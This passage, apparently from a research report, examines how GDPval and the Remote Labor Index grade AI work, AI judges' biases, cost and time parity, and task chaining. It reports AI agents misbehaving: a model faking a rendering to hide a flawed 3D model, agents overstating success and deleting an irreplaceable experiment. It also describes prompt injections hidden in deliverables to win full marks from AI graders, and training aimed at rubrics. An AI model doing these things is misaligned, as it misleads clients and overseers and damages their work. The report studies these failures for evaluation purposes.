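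RLI graders know which deliverable is the AI's, and their training covers typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images or a building that changes from one view to the next. This helps them notice real defects, but it might also make them look harder for faults in the AI's work than in the professional's. The instruction to overlook flaws that the professional's work shares may limit this bias.

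Visual polish also affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had much higher win rates on PDFs and slides than on plain text, which suggests this, although the tasks differed too. The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five points is better evidence, because the tasks stayed the same. It reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%, but it also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct, so better formatting may not account for the whole increase in win rate.

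Grading with rubrics may be less sensitive to appearance than comparing outputs side by side. Singh and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on GDPval's public tasks with and without a tool for viewing images, and an AI judge graded the results against rubrics written by OpenAI's experts. The model scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it. The newer model may need less visual checking than GPT-5 did, or the rubrics may mostly cover content, while people comparing two slide decks also notice which one looks better.

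Preferring good presentation is reasonable if a client will see the slides, but it is a problem when attractive work hides a mistake. An AI judge can be especially easy to mislead this way.

### The RLI's experiment with an AI judge

Grading the RLI by hand is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace human graders. The judge was an agent that inspected the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

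The center first calibrated the judge on four older models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had passed 3.3% of these models' deliverables, and the center adjusted a single threshold until the judge passed about the same share. It then applied the judge to two newer models with the same threshold.

| Model | Human graders | AI judge | Projects passed by humans | Projects passed by the judge |
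|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 15 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 20 | 45 |

People must have rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge passed. The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. It placed both new models above the older ones but greatly exaggerated their lead. It also put the two new models only two projects apart, while people had put them five apart.

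GPT-5.5's faked picture of the bathroom shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The picture alone doesn't show that the actual 3D model is misshapen, so a grader has to open the 3D file, turn the model around and compare its shape with the picture. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges struggle with such checks because they are bad at using the same professional software as the AIs they grade.

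Calibration made the judge's overall pass rate correct for the older models, but did not ensure that the judge passed the right projects. When most deliverables have obvious defects, a judge that relies on appearance can still get the pass rate right. Newer models produce more work that looks finished but has hidden faults, and the judge passes too much of it at the old threshold.

The change of scaffold may have made the judge's overrating worse. The newer models revised their work in response to an AI critic, so the faults that remain are those an AI reviewer misses. If the judge misses similar faults, it will overrate the work. The center did not test this explanation, but could do so by running the judge on work the same models produced without a critic.

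### Bias, consensus and training to the test

AI judges may also favour work by their own model family. OpenAI's judge for GDPval agreed less with human graders on work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models prefer their own answers. The judge also had no internet access, could run only Python and had difficulty with sounds other than speech, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable.

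One precaution is to choose a judge from another company. Google DeepMind used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in its benchmark, and Singh and colleagues see no sign that it favoured its own family, because GPT-6 Astra came last of four models. This is weak evidence, since Astra might have scored lower with a different judge. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later research linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to model family. If so, a judge could also favour a competitor's model that writes in a similar style.

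Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies. It found minimal self-preference when it checked the panel for its legal benchmark. A panel can reduce the influence of one biased judge, but it cannot correct an error that all its members make.

Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared three leading judges on the work of 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.99) but agreed less on individual outputs (0.72), and they were least consistent on high-quality work. The paper's conclusion is that the judges partly rely on the same superficial features. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

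Developers can also train models to satisfy a particular grader. OpenAI has published expert rubrics for GDPval's public tasks. As Yang and colleagues note, developers already use rubrics as rewards in training, so a published rubric can easily become a training target. A model trained on it might learn to include every rubric item without getting better at the job. Google DeepMind keeps its 200 test tasks private and has published ten others as examples.

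A deliverable can contain instructions to the grader, such as a hidden request for full marks. In research that *SoK* cites, such attacks on rubric-based AI graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. A human grader who found such a request in a contract would probably reject the contract.

### Which graders can support which claims

A grader can rank work correctly even if it marks every piece 40 points too low. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with the teaching assistants who had marked the same student projects out of 100. Four of the AI graders are shown here.

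| AI grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 points | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 points | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 points | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 points | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5 was extremely strict but had the highest correlation of all seven graders. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the teaching assistants' average marks but was the worst at distinguishing good projects from bad ones. If the pass mark were 60, a project that the assistants gave 80 would typically fail with Opus and pass with Haiku. The AI graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain some of their strictness.

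The direction of the error also varies. These graders were too strict. The RLI's judge was far too lenient, and the judge in the business study was on average 6.4 points more generous than people. Testers therefore cannot correct AI grades by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

The evidence is more favourable to AI judges when they rank models. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons closely match rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. But in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and AI judges generally agreed on which model was best but ranked the others quite differently. The AI judges also exaggerated the winning margins, and combining several judges did not help.

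An AI judge can support a claim that one model is clearly better than another, especially if human graders have confirmed the order on similar work. GDPval-AA's current ratings fit this use because they compare models only with one another. An AI judge is less reliable for close rankings.

To support a claim that AI has reached a professional level, qualified people have to compare the AI's work with a professional's, or with a standard that professionals accept, and they need the time and software to inspect the actual files. GDPval's human comparisons meet most of these conditions for office documents. The RLI's human grades meet most of them for freelance projects, although its graders now need to show that they agree on work close to the pass mark.

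An AI judge could support such a claim for specific requirements that experts have already written. In the Google DeepMind study, the judge agreed with experts on 96.2% of items, compared with 57.6% expected by chance. That study covered the more important items and used deliverables from current models. For broader judgments of quality, testers would have to recheck the judge against human graders whenever a new model came out, because the RLI's judge failed on exactly the models missing from its calibration.

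## Cost and time parity with human workers

Graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) look only at the deliverable, so an AI's work can pass regardless of what it cost to produce, but employers have to care about cost. An AI reaches cost parity when getting acceptable work from it, including review and repair, costs no more than having a person do the work, and time parity when it takes no longer. OpenAI's charter mentions neither, which leaves open whether a system that "outperforms" people must also be cheaper or faster.

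Whether a model would meet a cost parity requirement depends on what the calculation includes. On GDPval's public tasks, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the human experts by one method and only 1.18 times cheaper by another.

### How GDPval compares a model with an expert

Patwardhan and colleagues use four quantities, shown here with the averages for the 220 public tasks. GPT-5's time and price are calculated from their published ratios.

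| | Quantity | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | an expert does the task | 404 minutes | $361 |
| R | an expert reviews the AI's work | 109 minutes | $86 |
| M | GPT-5 does the task | about 4.5 minutes | about $0.76 |
| w | GPT-5's success rate | 39% | 39% |

The experts reported how long their tasks had taken, and other people from the occupation checked those figures. The review time is the average time graders needed on first seeing a task. The researchers converted hours to dollars using each occupation's median wage.

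The simplest comparison divides the human expert's time or cost (H) by the model's (M). GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper by this measure, which assumes that the expert uses all of the model's output without reviewing it.

A more realistic method has the expert try the model once, review the result, and do the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The review happens every time, and the extra work happens only when the model fails:

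expected time or cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, this gives

time: 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

cost: $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

An expert working alone takes 404 minutes and costs $361 per task. Using GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper, saving about 44 minutes and $54 per task. Even if GPT-5 were free, the work would still be only 1.18 times cheaper, because nearly all of the remaining cost is the expert's time.

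The expert can also ask for another attempt when the first one fails. A second attempt is necessary with probability 1 − w, a third with probability (1 − w)², and so on. Adding these up for at most *n* attempts gives

expected time or cost = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With up to three attempts, GPT-5 makes the work about 1.28 times faster. With no limit on attempts, the formula simplifies to (M + R) / w, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that the work becomes 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper.

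This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But a model that has failed at a task may keep failing at it. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the others, allowing three attempts would raise the average time to about 498 minutes, and the expert would be faster without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula instead overestimates the time, because a professional would change the request after a bad draft and review the next one more quickly, but they did not test how people behave.

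### The success rate a model needs

Trying the model once saves time if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H. Rearranging gives the break-even success rate:

w > (M + R) / H

The model's break-even success rate is about 28% for time (113.5 / 404) and about 24% for cost ($86.76 / $361). At these rates, the time or money saved on tasks the expert no longer has to do equals the amount spent on all the reviews. The rate stays the same however many attempts the expert allows, because each new attempt has the same chance of success and takes the same time and money.

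GPT-4o's success rate of 12.5% was far too low to save experts time. Trying it once slowed them to 0.87 times their normal speed, and trying it repeatedly slowed them to 0.46 times. OpenAI's o4-mini had a success rate of 29.1%, just high enough to save time.

These thresholds depend on average task time and cost, and the paper reports more than one set of averages for the same 220 tasks. One summary gives means of 9.49 hours and $398 per task, which would lower the break-even rates to about 20% for time and 22% for cost.

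Even if GPT-5 succeeded every time, an expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable, so the work could become at most about 3.6 times faster and 4.2 times cheaper.

The next table applies the formulas to higher success rates. Only the first row contains published results. The other rows are illustrative and keep GPT-5's speed and price and the review time fixed, although all three may differ for later models.

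| Success rate | Where the rate comes from | One try: faster / cheaper | Unlimited tries: faster / cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | GPT-5 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |
| 60% | GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only | 1.47 / 1.56 | 2.14 / 2.50 |
| 74% | GPT-5.2 Pro, wins and ties | 1.85 / 2.00 | 2.63 / 3.08 |
| 84.9% | GPT-5.5, wins and ties | 2.32 / 2.56 | 3.02 / 3.53 |
| 100% | a perfect model | 3.56 / 4.16 | 3.56 / 4.16 |

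At a success rate of 74%, then, the AI would halve the cost of the work, at least on these assumptions.

Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as the share of deliverables that graders rate better than the expert's. This is a strange standard for deciding whether to redo work, because an employer could use a draft that ties with the expert's, and often one that is slightly worse. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables judged some of them usable, and these plus the wins make up about 82% of its deliverables. If the expert redoes only the other 18%, GPT-5 makes the work about 2.2 times faster and 2.4 times cheaper. Changing the pass rule from "better than the expert" to "fit for use" therefore saves more time and money than raising GPT-5's win rate from 39% to 74% would.

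### Human work that the formulas leave out

GDPval's formulas don't count the time experts spent writing the requests and gathering the files before the test began. If preparing a task for GPT-5 takes more than 44 minutes longer than starting the task oneself, the time saving disappears. Shorter requests could reduce preparation time, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length.

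The review time is probably longer than it would be in many workplaces. The graders were new to the task and had at least two deliverables to compare, while someone who delegates their own work already knows what they want. If review took half as long, GPT-5 would make the work 1.32 times faster, and a perfect model would make it almost seven times faster.

Experts can also repair a bad draft instead of starting again. Even if every GPT-5 draft needed repair, using the model would save time as long as the repairs took less than about 72% of the time needed to do the task from scratch. Repair time is harder to estimate than the time to redo the task, because the expert first has to find the mistakes.

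Using averages creates another problem. The published ratios match a calculation that applies the average success rate to the average task, but in the 2025 results models failed more often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. If half of an expert's tasks take two hours and half take 12, and the AI succeeds on 60% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones, its average success rate is 39%, like GPT-5's.

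| | Calculated from averages | Calculated task by task |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing failed work | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Model and review | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Total per task | 6.2 hours | 7.2 hours |

The expert would need seven hours per task without AI, so the apparent saving becomes a small loss. An employer who knew which tasks the AI usually fails at could avoid much of this loss by not delegating them.

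The formulas assume that human work needs no review, but many employers review their staff's work, and some of it is unacceptable too. If every human deliverable also needed a 109-minute review, the break-even success rate for time would fall from 28% to 22%.

Time estimates from usage records look far better for AI. Anthropic reports that the average chat task takes a person an estimated 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude, a twelvefold gain in speed. But Claude made these estimates from the conversations, so they cannot include the time users spent afterwards checking and correcting its work. The true gain could be large but much less than twelvefold.

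### When unreviewed work stops paying

Skipping the review saves most of the cost but removes the protection against serious mistakes. Experts called 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, which is about 1.8% of all its deliverables.

An employer who uses GPT-5's work unreviewed saves about $360 per task compared with paying an expert. Over 55 tasks, that adds up to almost $20,000. If the average catastrophic error costs more than this, the employer loses money:

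break-even damage = (H − M) / catastrophe rate = $360 / 0.0183 ≈ $19,700

This calculation assigns no cost to work that is bad but not catastrophic. If the employer has to pay an expert to redo each bad deliverable, the break-even damage falls to about $16,600. The calculation also assumes that experts never make catastrophic errors. If they made them on 1% of tasks, the break-even damage would rise to about $43,000, because only the AI's errors above that rate would count against it. Patwardhan and colleagues did not have the experts' deliverables rated for severity, so nobody can tell which correction is larger.

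An average across 44 occupations is a poor guide to any one of them, because a wrong diagnosis could easily cost $20,000 and a confusing slide deck rarely will. The 3% figure for how often such errors happen is only a rough estimate.

Expert review reduces the risk of catastrophic errors but doesn't remove it. GPT-5 saves only $54 per task when an expert reviews its work. If reviewers miss one catastrophic error in ten, and each missed error does about $30,000 of damage, the expected losses cancel out the saving.

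### Dollars earned and autoflation

The RLI includes the price of each project, so researchers can calculate how much of the clients' spending AI could replace. One of the two measures Mazeika and colleagues report, "dollars earned," adds up the human prices of the projects an agent completed acceptably. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 averaged about $287, less than half the average of about $600 across the index.

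The "dollars earned" metric does not subtract the cost of running the AI. Autoflation accounts for this cost by measuring how much the total cost of all 240 projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each.

The weakness of autoflation is that it counts failed attempts as free, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects the AI would complete. Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $600 each from a freelancer. An AI attempt costs $150 per project, and two of the ten succeed.

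| Method | Total cost | Change from hiring freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers do all ten | $6,000 | none |
| AI does only the two it can complete | $5,100 | 15% cheaper |
| AI tries all ten, freelancers redo eight | $6,300 | 5% more expensive |

Autoflation would be 15%, even though a client who cannot predict which tasks the AI will complete successfully would lose money. The measure also leaves out the work of inspecting all ten deliverables, which the client would have to do. Autoflation is best understood as the most a perfectly informed buyer could save.

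Even that limit was low in 2025. The results for all the agents in the paper add up to $6,626, or 4.6% of the projects' total cost of $143,991. Autoflation from these agents could not have exceeded 4.6%, even if they had cost nothing to run and each had completed different projects.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety set budgets of $50 or $150 per project. These are much lower than the average project price, but the models failed at most projects, and the money spent on failures counts toward the cost of each success. The last column below divides the most a model could have spent on all 240 projects by the number of projects that graders accepted.

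| Model | Budget per project | Projects accepted | Maximum AI spending per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 15 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 20 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 38 | $947 |

These figures are upper limits, because the center set the budgets high enough that models would not reach them on too many projects. Actual spending per accepted project could be well below the human price. But if Fable 5 had used its whole budget, a client would have saved money by trying it on every project only if it completed at least 25% of them. It completed 15.8%.

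Fable 5.2's later score of 41.3% is above that level. If each attempt cost the same $150, each accepted project would cost about $364 in AI spending. That is less than the average project price but more than the median of $200. A client with a typical small commission might still do better to hire a freelancer straight away, even though AI completes far more projects than a year earlier.

### Which wage to compare with

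Hourly rates for human work differ widely between GDPval and the RLI. GDPval's $361 for 404 minutes is about $54 an hour. The average RLI project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, which is about $22 an hour. At GDPval's hourly rate, the same project would cost around $1,550, so a $150 AI budget would be about 10% of the human price instead of 24%.

Both figures probably understate the cost of human work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts are unusually experienced and would earn more than the median wage. An employer also pays for benefits, office space and recruitment. Most of the RLI projects with a known date are from the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation.

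When a human reviews the AI's work, the assumed wage has little effect on the success rate GPT-5 needs to break even. Doubling the wage doubles the cost of both the expert's work and the review, so the break-even rate stays at about 24%. The reviewer's wage relative to the expert's matters more. If a senior colleague on twice the expert's wage checks the work, the break-even rate rises to 48% and GPT-5 no longer saves money.

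The human worker's wage matters a great deal when the AI itself is expensive or when nobody reviews its work. The same model could then be cheaper than a lawyer in New York but more expensive than a freelancer in a low-wage country. A claim of cost parity needs to specify which worker the AI is compared with.

### Prices and running times in late 2026

GPT-5 needed a few minutes and less than a dollar for a GDPval task. Today's best models often work for much longer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on its Intelligence Index (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the model wrote almost four times as much as the median competitor.

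The Intelligence Index contains different tasks from GDPval, but the figures roughly show how much an expensive model changes the calculation. If the model took 45 minutes and cost $26.54, with everything else as before, the break-even success rate would be 38% for time and 31% for cost. A perfect model would make the work 2.6 times faster and 3.2 times cheaper, which are smaller gains than at GPT-5's speed and price.

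The time figures assume that the expert waits while the model works. O'Shei suggests using Fable 5.2 for jobs that can run overnight, such as searching through legal documents. The expert then loses no working time, and the break-even rate for their own hours falls back to 27%. To measure time parity, a manager who wants to free up staff therefore needs to count only human minutes, while a client with a deadline in an hour has to count the model's minutes too.

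OpenAI's models have become faster on at least one kind of work. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If each score is the share of tasks completed, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, Astra takes about 55 minutes per completed task and Sol about 114.

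Cost comparisons between companies are less reliable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two published ones that contradict each other. Even with the same model, the cost of a task depends on the wording of the request, the effort setting, the scaffold, and how much of the input the provider has cached, so a single price per task is an average for one set-up.

The price of any given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a set of difficult science questions cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004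 per question.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other estimates differ, but all show costs falling rapidly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold drop per year, and cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, using Artificial Analysis's prices, found a roughly thirtyfold drop in the year to August 2026.

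Some of the decline in prices may not last. Nils Lehr, who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss. Those companies would have to raise their prices if the investment stopped. None of the study's five tests consists of office work or freelance projects, where prices may fall at a different rate.

Cutting a model's price also lowers the total cost of a task by a smaller proportion as long as people review the work. A 13-fold price cut would reduce GPT-5's part of the $307 cost of a GDPval task from 76 cents to about six cents. For a model that costs $26.54 per task, the same cut would lower the break-even success rate from 31% to about 24%. After that, employers can save more only if reviews become quicker or the model fails less often.

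### Whether an expensive success still counts

If AGI depends only on what a system can do, as Morris and colleagues argue, an AI that can write an excellent contract has that ability even if the contract costs $10,000. Requiring cost parity would make a system's status as AGI depend on things unrelated to its ability, such as electricity prices, competition between AI companies and lawyers' wages.

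A test with no spending limit is hard to interpret because developers can raise a model's score by spending more. They can run the model many times and pick the best result, or let it keep revising. Two models that both complete 40% of projects are not equally capable if one had ten times the budget. The Center for AI Safety found that with an AI critic, a larger budget led to better deliverables, and it plans to study how much extra spending helps.

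A model's ability to complete a task may not matter economically if it costs too much. According to Kan and colleagues, many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. An employer with routine paperwork would choose a cheaper model or leave the work to a person.

Research is a harder case because nobody knows beforehand what a success is worth. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement, with experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. A fair comparison would include computing time on both sides, since human researchers need it too. The agents did not match the human result at any level of spending tested, so a cost per success cannot be calculated.

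Testers can avoid choosing between these views by publishing two scores, one for all the work that meets the human standard and one for only the part that also costs no more than a person. They would need to publish the budget, the wage and the date alongside the scores. In the imaginary cold-storage firm, the AI did 55% of the work, weighted by wages, when ties counted in its favour. Suppose its supply contracts cost 25% more than the lawyer's, including the cost of checking them, and its other work is cheaper than the staff's. The first score is still 55%, but the second is 35%, because the contracts make up 20% of the firm's wages.

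With a threshold of one half, the AI qualifies on ability but fails on cost, though it might not fail for long. If the total cost of the contracts fell 13-fold per year, they would reach cost parity in about a month, and the cost score would jump from 35% to 55% with no change in the quality of the AI's work. But if most of that cost is the lawyer's time for checking, the score could stay at 35% for years even as computing gets cheaper.

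## Whether passing separate tasks amounts to autonomous work

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most work. An AI could pass every task in a task-share test while people still did everything that connects the tasks. Some economists also object to adding up separate tasks, because this gives the wrong answer when a job needs all of them done well.

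### The human work around a test

People do at least four things for the AI in a typical test:

- **Choosing the task.** Somebody has already decided that the work is worth doing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert.
- **Writing the brief.** GDPval's requests can specify how to approach the problem and how to format the result.
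- **Gathering the files.** About two thirds of GDPval tasks come with at least one reference file, and the request may say where in the file to look.
- **Checking the result.** Graders find out whether the work is usable, so the AI doesn't have to know.

Human freelancers also receive briefs and files, and managers check their staff's work. Such help therefore counts against an AI only if the AI needs more than a person would.

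In an OpenAI experiment on how much the brief matters, Patwardhan and colleagues removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable. The shortened briefs averaged 42% of the original length. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

So GPT-5's success depended partly on the brief, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs more guidance than a person. Patwardhan and colleagues tested only GPT-5 on the short requests, and a professional who had never seen the full versions might have done worse too. A professional could also have asked questions, but GPT-5 had to submit its work without asking any. Epoch AI's workplace test, in which no model met the employee standard, is better evidence that AI needs more help than staff do.

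### How steps combine

An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), if the steps succeed or fail independently and a single error ruins the job. Under the same assumptions, a job with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, where *p* is the success rate per step.

| Success rate per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
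| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a similar model for METR's tasks, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a ratio of only a quarter to a sixth.

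Agents therefore did worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than they would have if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. Ord has since concluded that this risk probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the data, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an AI gets 99% of steps right in half of all ten-step tasks and 81% in the other half. It averages 90% per step, but it completes about 90% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. Raising the 90% average to the tenth power gives 35%, which is too low because the difficult steps are concentrated in certain tasks.

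### Errors that agents repair or miss

The multiplication also assumes that any error makes the whole job fail. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. If the same rate applied to the ten-step job, the AI would complete 35% of jobs without error and another 20% despite making at least one error, for a total of 55%.

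Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that programming agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the software environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but got stuck. Office work may provide even less feedback. In the long workflows studied in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), high-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were discovered only at the final step.

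One error also makes others more likely. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This makes jobs with an error harder to rescue, but it doesn't lower the 35% figure, which counts only jobs without errors. Agents can also learn from a mistake. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that when an agent recovered from two errors of the same type, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of cases.

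The 35% figure is too high if steps become harder inside a longer job. Zhao tested this with chains of simple calculations. The first 24 steps were the same whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued. The main cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. Leading agents may be less sensitive to this than a small model doing artificial sums, but testers who give a model one step at a time would miss the problem in any model.

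An agent can also complete a task but cause damage along the way. In one run that counted as solved, an agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on tasks with and without added hazards, such as injected instructions and faults. With several hazards combined, the share of runs with collateral damage rose from 1.5% to 20.0%, and the share in which the agent overstated its success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

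If AI could do the checking reliably, people could stop doing that part of the work too. General-purpose models are not yet good at it. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A small model they trained to check work did better. When it chose the best of several attempts, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a test of programming.

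### O-ring jobs and weak links

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production to jobs that AI partly automates. In that theory, one badly done task can ruin the whole product, so Gans and Goldfarb multiply the qualities of a job's tasks instead of adding them. Kremer named the theory after the faulty rubber seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

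*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, explains the model. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and a task's quality is *a* times the hours spent on it. If AI takes over *k* tasks and does each at quality *θ*, the worker can spend more time on the rest:

output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a job has five tasks and the worker has 40 hours. Eight hours on a task gives a quality of 1, so output, the product of the five qualities, is also 1. AI then takes over three tasks, at a quality of only 0.8 each. The worker now has 20 hours for each of the other two, which raises their quality to 2.5, and output becomes 0.8³ × 2.5² = 3.2. AI does 60% of the tasks, yet the worker is more valuable than before. Without the worker, the last two tasks have a quality of zero, so the job's output is zero.

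The model exaggerates the gain if extra time brings diminishing returns, as it usually does. A lawyer who spends 2.5 times as long on a contract is unlikely to make it 2.5 times as good. But diminishing returns do not change the conclusion that output falls to zero without the worker.

The task-share formula adds up the tasks an AI passes, so the AI in the cold-storage firm scores 55% when ties count. If the firm cannot operate without working refrigerators, the AI cannot run any of the business alone. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, indices that add them up overstate how much labour AI will displace.

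Jobs with the same share of automated tasks can also have very different prospects. Imas's newsletter compares long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, with management consultants, who have seven or eight connected tasks. Automating that one core task could eliminate the driver's job, while consultants may keep theirs after AI takes over several tasks. Simply adding up tasks works better when they are independent, as when a late sales report doesn't spoil a supply contract.

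Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that no task can fully replace another, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit output. How strict the limit is depends on σ, which measures how easily one task substitutes for another and is below 1 in their model. If the output of a share *s* of equally important tasks becomes unlimited while the others stay the same, total output is multiplied by

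(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

In an illustration by Jones, described in Conversable Economist (2026), GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.2. If σ is 0.5, output doubles, so the result depends heavily on σ. In either case, the last few tasks matter most. An AI that passes 95% of tasks may be much further from replacing human labour than the remaining 5% suggests.

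### Working without a check at every step

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do a step. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person verifies it. In an automated step, the AI's output goes to the next AI step without a human check.

In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, and AI then finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist checks only the report before presenting it, so the search and analysis count as automated and the report as augmented. Anthropic's usage index defines automation more loosely.

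Under the stricter definition, a GDPval win is evidence that AI can do augmented work. OpenAI does not test whether the rest of the job still succeeds when a later step uses the deliverable.

Since one check can cover a whole chain of steps, the amount of human involvement depends partly on where the steps AI can do fall within a job. If AI can do steps 2, 3 and 4, a person may need to check only once, but if it can do steps 1, 3 and 5, a person has to step in repeatedly, although the task share is the same. Demirer and colleagues found that AI use clusters in neighbouring steps. When two workflows had the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI less in the one where those steps were more scattered. A language model supplied the order of tasks for part of this analysis, but the clustering also appeared in business processes documented by practitioners.

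### Agents that get expert feedback

Upwork (2025) announced that expert help had raised AI agents' completion rates by up to 70%. The figure comes from *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 322 jobs from Upwork's own marketplace. Freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an agent passed only if it met all the critical and important ones. When it failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong and the agent could try again.

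| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% |
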